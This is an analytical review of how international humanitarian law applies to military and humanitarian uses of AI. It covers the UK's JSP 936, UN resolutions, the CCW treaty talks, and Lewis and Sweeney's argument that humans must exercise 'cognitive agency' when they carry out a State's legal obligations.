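They expect this to cause trouble late in a project, when a legal adviser may find a serious problem in a nearly finished system. The ministry must then either pay for a redesign or risk breaking the law by using the system. A weapons review may not catch the problem sooner, and they think some decision-support systems don't need one. Corporate codes are a weak substitute. Palantir, a US data company that supplies militaries, accepts a responsibility to build products "informed" by its customers' legal obligations, which may fall short of ensuring compliance. Helsing, a defense start-up, promises to put ethics, which is distinct from law, at the center of its work.

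Ethical language can also obscure what the law allows. JSP 936 requires an assessment of AI's impact on everyone it affects, including the targets of military action, so that the effects are "as positive as possible" and any negative ones are justified. Sari and Evans ask whether this means that killing an enemy combatant with the help of AI needs a justification that the law does not require. A ministry could choose such a standard, but officers need to know whether it has. Sari and Evans propose a remedy close to Lewis's: the ministry should treat law and ethics as distinct, work out what its legal obligations require for particular uses, and share those requirements with industry early. The ministry has begun some of this work, including a revision of its law of armed conflict manual.

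### The push for binding rules

Hardly any government disputes that the law applies to military AI. In December 2024, 159 States voted for UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239, which affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. Two voted against it and five abstained. Another resolution, in December 2025, led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026.

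In its briefing for those exchanges, Human Rights Watch credits the Declaration and the REAIM summits with raising awareness, but warns that their abstract language of responsibility "risks erasing" obligations that States already have. The briefing cites no State that treats the principles as a replacement for international law, and the Declaration repeats that military AI must comply with that law. Companies in Britain seem to read JSP 936 as a statement of ethical standards only, which supports a weaker version of the concern.

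Human Rights Watch's discussion of speed is a stronger criticism of the Declaration. Commanders need training, information, time and procedures to judge an attack, and none of the Declaration's ten measures covers time. According to investigative reporting cited in the briefing, Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system nominated. In the US-led campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, American forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System with Anthropic's Claude model to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Senior officials attributed much of the campaign's pace to AI. Human Rights Watch argues that a military that chooses such a pace cannot use lack of time to excuse skipping feasible precautions. State A's officer, who approved the truck strike in eight seconds, might have had excellent training on a well-tested model and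 still have broken the rule requiring those precautions.

The organization wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until States have put rules and guarantees in place. It also wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

That treaty is still some way off. The member States of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, and the talks ran past their Friday deadline while negotiators considered a non-binding deal (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). On Saturday morning the conference failed to open treaty negotiations because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument",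 but did not settle its content or legal status. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026).

Even a binding protocol might not help State B. State A's model only flags vehicles, and an officer decides which to attack, so the model would probably not count as an autonomous weapon. The claim over the truck strike would still depend on the existing law of armed conflict and State responsibility.

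## 2023 to 2026: must a human carry out the law's obligations?

All three lists in the 2022 chapter start from the premise that humans exercise and implement the law. Lewis supported it there mainly with a 2016 Swiss paper and the US *Law of War Manual*. In January 2025, he returned to it with Hannah Sweeney, a graduate researcher at PILAC, in *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (Lewis and Sweeney, 2025). They split the premise into two claims. The first is that only humans can administer the performance of a State's obligations under IHL, and the second is that humans must exercise "cognitive agency" when they do so. They present both as arguable readings of existing law, not as a new policy.

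The first premise is about who must be in charge. The second, about what that person must do mentally, is much harder to establish.

### The argument from how States act

A State can act only through people, such as soldiers, ministers and officials. The International Law Commission says so in its commentary on State responsibility, quoting a 1923 opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice. Lewis and Sweeney infer that a State can ultimately give only natural persons the legal capacity to act for it. When lawyers laid the foundations of the system, no State could do anything without people.

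They then reason backwards from State responsibility. If a State fails to perform an obligation, lawyers attribute the failure to it through the conduct of people. If a State left an obligation entirely to an AI system, with no human conduct behind what the system did, nobody could attribute the result to the State. They conclude that a State cannot perform an IHL obligation by relying solely on AI.

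Their evidence from governments is much broader than in 2022. In August 2024, ten States, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, wrote in draft articles on autonomous weapons that "IHL imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not machines". Seven European States, including France and Germany, reaffirmed that year that individual responsibility can never pass to a machine. Russia wrote that responsibility rests with the official who assigns the system its mission and orders its use. States that disagree sharply about a treaty on autonomous weapons seem to agree on this point.

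However, most of these statements are about who is accountable for a violation. A government can insist that its officers remain accountable and still rely on software for most of the reasoning before a strike. The ICRC comes closer to the second premise, because it holds that combatants must make the judgments the rules on hostilities require and cannot transfer this duty to software. But the ICRC is not a State and does not make the law.

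The treaty text offers better support, at least for attacks. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I directs its duty to take precautions at "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which appears to mean particular people.

### What cognitive agency requires

Lewis and Sweeney define cognitive agency as "a conscientious and intentional operation of mind" by one or more people whom the State has authorized to act for it. Through this agency, those people ensure that the cognitive tasks in an obligation are done. "Conscientious" means that they are aware of the obligation, and "intentional" means that they intend to fulfill it in good faith. They must also ensure that each task meets a sufficient standard, whether a human performs it or, if the law permits, an AI system does.

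Only some of the thinking people do in a war counts as performing a State's obligation. A commander who weighs the expected civilian harm of an attack is performing one, but a civilian who decides whether to flee is not, even though she also carries out many cognitive tasks.

Cognitive agency also differs from the intent and knowledge that prosecutors must prove in a criminal trial. An officer who approves a strike without thinking about civilians may lack the state of mind that a war crime requires, but his State may still have failed in its obligation because he did not exercise cognitive agency. A commander who knows the law and deliberately attacks civilians has criminal intent, but he has not exercised cognitive agency because he did not try in good faith to carry out the obligation.

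Lewis and Sweeney concede that the term has no recognized meaning in international law and that legal doctrine does not list it as a requirement. They argue that it describes, in new words, what the existing rules presuppose. This is plausible for rules that require people to assess something, because nobody can follow them without thinking. It is less clear for plain prohibitions. A commander who bombs an isolated ammunition store without considering the law may have neglected his duty to take precautions, but it would be odd to say that his State had failed to observe the ban on attacking civilians. Lewis and Sweeney assert that every IHL obligation requires this operation of mind, but they analyze only two, and both require an assessment.

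### Eight tasks in one proportionality decision

One of the two is the rule of proportionality in attack. Suppose a commander is considering an air strike on an ammunition store next to a bakery. The left-hand column lists the tasks that Lewis and Sweeney derive from the rule, and the right-hand column lists uses of AI invented for this example.

| Cognitive task | Where AI might help |
|---|---|
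| 1. Gather information about civilians in the area at the time | Count people in drone footage, hour by hour |
| 2. Gather information about civilian objects | Mark the bakery and nearby homes on satellite images |
| 3. Gather information about the military advantage and evaluate it | Estimate how much ammunition is inside and which units need it |
| 4. Consider whether the information is reasonable in quality and quantity | Point out old images and gaps in coverage |
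| 5. Work out the expected civilian harm | Model the blast for different bombs and times of day |
| 6. Judge what harm would be excessive | Retrieve earlier decisions for comparison |
| 7. Compare the expected harm with the advantage in light of that judgment | Set out the estimates side by side |
| 8. Refrain from any attack that may be excessive | Warn the commander before a strike that exceeds a set limit |

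Suppose the software predicts three civilian deaths at night and 25 in the morning, when people queue for bread. A commander might then wait until dark, but the prediction does not settle whether three deaths would be excessive. That depends partly on how much the ammunition matters and partly on a value judgment. If an engineer programmed a limit of five deaths, whoever chose the limit would have made part of the judgment in advance, without knowing what this particular ammunition store is worth. Lewis and Sweeney considered treating such value judgments as a separate "moral agency", but decided to include them in cognitive agency.

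They argue that if the software labels the strike "proportionate" and the commander just clicks to approve it, this would arguably not count, because the commander has done too little of the thinking. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites a press report that describes something similar with Israel's Lavender system. According to one source, officers often used the few seconds they spent on each target only to check that it was male. That check performs none of the first seven tasks.

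The case is harder when a commander spends weeks testing the software, restricts it to conditions in which it works well, and then approves its recommendations quickly. Under the definition, a person can ensure that a task meets the standard without performing it, so some of the required thought might happen before the strike, though Lewis and Sweeney do not say how much. It could hardly all happen in advance, because the commander still has to know what is special about this target on this day.

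They deliberately leave open which tasks AI may perform. The answer may differ from one obligation to another, and they want governments to state their own positions. They expect these could range from insisting that humans perform every task without AI to permitting extensive reliance on it under certain conditions. They add that people arguably ought to use AI in some circumstances, such as when a well-validated tool gives a fuller picture of where civilians are. Leaving the question open is understandable in a paper about what existing law requires, since States make that law and have said little on the point, but it means a commander cannot learn from the paper whether software may perform the fifth task.

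Their other example is the detention of foreign civilians in a State's own territory, which the Fourth Geneva Convention allows only if security makes it "absolutely necessary". The tasks include reconsidering each decision at least twice a year. Software could easily send a reminder, but a person would have to look at the case afresh.

### Objections to the premise

The argument from history has a weakness. If only humans could act for a State when the drafters wrote the law, their not mentioning machines does not show that they reserved the role for humans. Legal systems also grant some form of legal status to non-humans such as companies and rivers, and in 2022 an Argentine court found that a puma was a subject of rights. Lewis and Sweeney regard these as special cases and found no court or legislature that had given an AI system rights or duties.

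Their main reply is about the burden of proof. They found no State that expressly claims an artificial agent can administer IHL obligations. They admit this does not prove that States accept the opposite, but suggest that the existing position arguably holds until States deliberately change it. This is a reasonable way to decide who is in charge, but it helps much less in deciding how much that person may delegate, because there is no established position on delegation.

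A second objection is that machines may come to perform some of the tasks better than people. Lewis and Sweeney answer that this confuses administering an obligation with executing the tasks it contains. A commander has always been able to ask an engineer how far a blast will reach, and remains in command even if the engineer is better at calculating it. The distinction is sound, but it becomes harder to maintain as software takes on more of the tasks. If the software performs all of the first seven, the human only has to make sure that it performed them well, which may be impossible for anyone who could not have done them.

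According to Bo, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in a 2023 article that autonomous weapons could identify targets more accurately than soldiers and comply better with IHL, because they lack soldiers' cognitive biases and negative emotions. Heller also thinks critics hold the weapons to an unfair standard on accountability. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, even if it turns out to be full of civilians. Heller therefore considers an accountability gap for autonomous weapons a concern only if it is larger than the existing gap for human soldiers.

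Bo replies that the comparison between humans and machines is artificial. Militaries mostly plan to combine the two, and the United Kingdom calls this its default approach. Human choices enter the system when workers label the training data, and again when someone decides that a person who often changes phone numbers may be a combatant. The system's output then shapes the officer's decision, so an error may not be attributable to either one alone. Few statistics exist on human errors in targeting, so there is no clear benchmark for machines. Finally, compliance takes more than classifying objects, because distinction and proportionality require judgment about the context.

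The lack of a benchmark also prevents critics from showing that machines do worse. Bo's reply leaves open the possibility that a well-designed combination of people and software would harm fewer civilians than people alone, which would be a strong reason to use it. But Heller's argument is about how well people or machines perform the tasks, and Lewis and Sweeney can accept better performance and still claim that a human must administer the obligation.

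Gregor Noll, another legal scholar, is far more pessimistic and thinks algorithmic warfare cannot be subject to law at all. If he is right, no amount of testing or supervision could satisfy Lewis's preconditions. One possible answer is that people still decide whether to start using an algorithm and whether to continue, and lawyers can judge those decisions even if they cannot judge each step inside the software. But this answer holds only as long as people really make those decisions instead of merely following the algorithm.

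### Does every act need a human behind it?

The "responsibility gap" is the worry that an AI system could do something unlawful for which nobody would answer. Lewis discussed it in *War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* (2023), part of a special journal issue on the subject. Gaeta and Bo explain in their *Introduction* to the issue that he separates the terms responsibility, liability and accountability, and distinguishes a State's responsibility from an individual's guilt. The latter distinction matters because a gap is much more likely in criminal law, where prosecutors normally have to prove intent and knowledge. A State can generally be responsible without proof of fault.

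Lewis and Sweeney nevertheless warn that there could be a gap for States too, if lawyers cannot trace a use of AI to at least one human who acts for the State. How serious this gap is depends on what kind of link to a human is required.

In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin argues that State responsibility always depends on human conduct, and arguably on a causal link between that conduct and the breach. An operator who formally supervises a system but cannot influence the outcome may not provide that link. Boutin would then look at the earlier conduct of the commanders who deployed the system, the officials who bought it or the developers who built it. For example, a decision to deploy a system without verifying its reliability can contribute directly to a violation.

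Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, rejects the causal requirement. She argues that attribution is a legal operation, not a finding about physical causes. She relies on Roberto Ago, whose reports to the International Law Commission shaped its rules on attribution and who said that attribution has nothing to do with natural causality. If members of the armed forces deploy a weapon, the attack is the State's act, even if the weapon does something nobody intended or could foresee. She also considers Boutin inconsistent because, on her reading, Boutin accepts the decision to deploy as a sufficient link for systems that an operator can override but finds it too weak for systems that no one can override.

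Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, uses a hypothetical case to reach much the same conclusion. Villagers carrying machetes flee from an armed group toward a military base at night, and the base's automated defense system identifies them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they wrongly confirm the threat, and he authorizes fire. In the other, the system fires without separate confirmation. Pacholska thinks the State is responsible in the second version because the commander's decision to use such a system was wrongful and is attributable to the State.

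She thinks the State may not be responsible in the first case. If the commander took every feasible precaution and made an honest and reasonable mistake, there was arguably no breach. She considers this the real gap, and AI did not create it. Gaeta disagrees because, on her reading, a State can break the ban on attacking civilians by mistake. The same disagreement would arise over the truck strike in the earlier example. On any of these views, the officer's approval makes the strike State A's act, so lawyers would argue about whether a reasonable mistake is still a violation.

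Pacholska also worries that it would be unfair to discipline a commander if a thoroughly tested, fully autonomous weapon malfunctioned in the conditions for which it was tested. She proposes that the law might treat such weapons as agents of the State for the purpose of attribution. The State could then answer for the weapon's conduct without a finding against the commander. She says explicitly that this would change the law and that she does not mean to give the weapons legal personality.

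Gaeta's account fits the Commission's rules better than a causal test does. Under her account, State responsibility requires people to use the system on the State's behalf, but it does not require a separate human decision behind everything the system does. The gap that Lewis and Sweeney fear would be narrow, because when a military uses a weapon, someone acting for the State has almost always decided to deploy it.

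This also weakens part of their argument for the second premise. A State is responsible for its soldiers' careless acts as well as their conscientious ones, so the rules on attribution cannot establish that anyone must think conscientiously. The case for cognitive agency has to rest on the particular obligation. It is strong for proportionality, which nobody can apply without judging whether harm is excessive.

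### The 2026 paper on humanitarian relief

In July 2026 Lewis applied the idea to the use of AI in relief work, a subject he had raised in 2020. Lewis and Wiheba (2026) wrote *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict* for government lawyers and officials who may soon receive proposals for such use. They found few public examples of States relying on AI extensively for this work so far, although aid organizations already do. The Danish Refugee Council, for instance, has tested a model that forecasts displacement one to three years ahead.

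Their main example is a conflict that has displaced hundreds of thousands of civilians. A liaison officer coordinates relief with an impartial humanitarian organization, and the State is considering a machine-learning model that forecasts food shortages, predicts where people will move and suggests delivery routes. The authors propose five considerations:

1. **The obligations and humanitarian aims.** The State must facilitate relief and protect relief workers and supplies. The aim is to reach civilians in need impartially, so moving supplies efficiently is not enough.
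2. **The cognitive tasks.** The officer has to assess need, weigh security risks, find suitable routes and recognize relief personnel.
3. **The role of AI.** The model's forecast might be background information, a recommendation that the officer normally follows, or in practice the decision itself.
4. **The effect on the activity.** The model might reveal needs that people had overlooked. It might also rely on outdated data or favor some groups over others.
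5. **The human's position.** The officer must remain capable of exercising sufficient cognitive agency, which includes questioning the model's output where necessary.

Suppose the model estimates need partly from mobile phone activity, and shelling has destroyed the phone masts in one district. The model might rate the district as nearly empty and route the trucks elsewhere. A local aid worker knows that thousands of people are sheltering there. If the officer treats the forecast as background information, he can call the aid worker and change the route. If his superiors expect him to follow the model unless he can prove it wrong, people may go hungry before he can do so.

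The fourth consideration goes beyond the law, because a tool might be lawful and still make relief less humane, for example by overlooking local knowledge that is hard to put into data. The fifth goes further than the 2025 definition, which required a person to be aware of the obligation, act in good faith and ensure that the tasks met a sufficient standard. Lewis and Wiheba also want that person to evaluate the relevant information, use judgment where warranted and take responsibility for decisions made with AI.

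They set no threshold for "sufficient" cognitive agency, just as the 2022 chapter set none for sufficient understanding. But they name things a State can check, such as whether the officer can understand and evaluate the output, and what training and documentation he has. For the district without phone masts, a State could at least require the model's developers to tell the officer which data are missing, and it could authorize him to send the trucks anyway.
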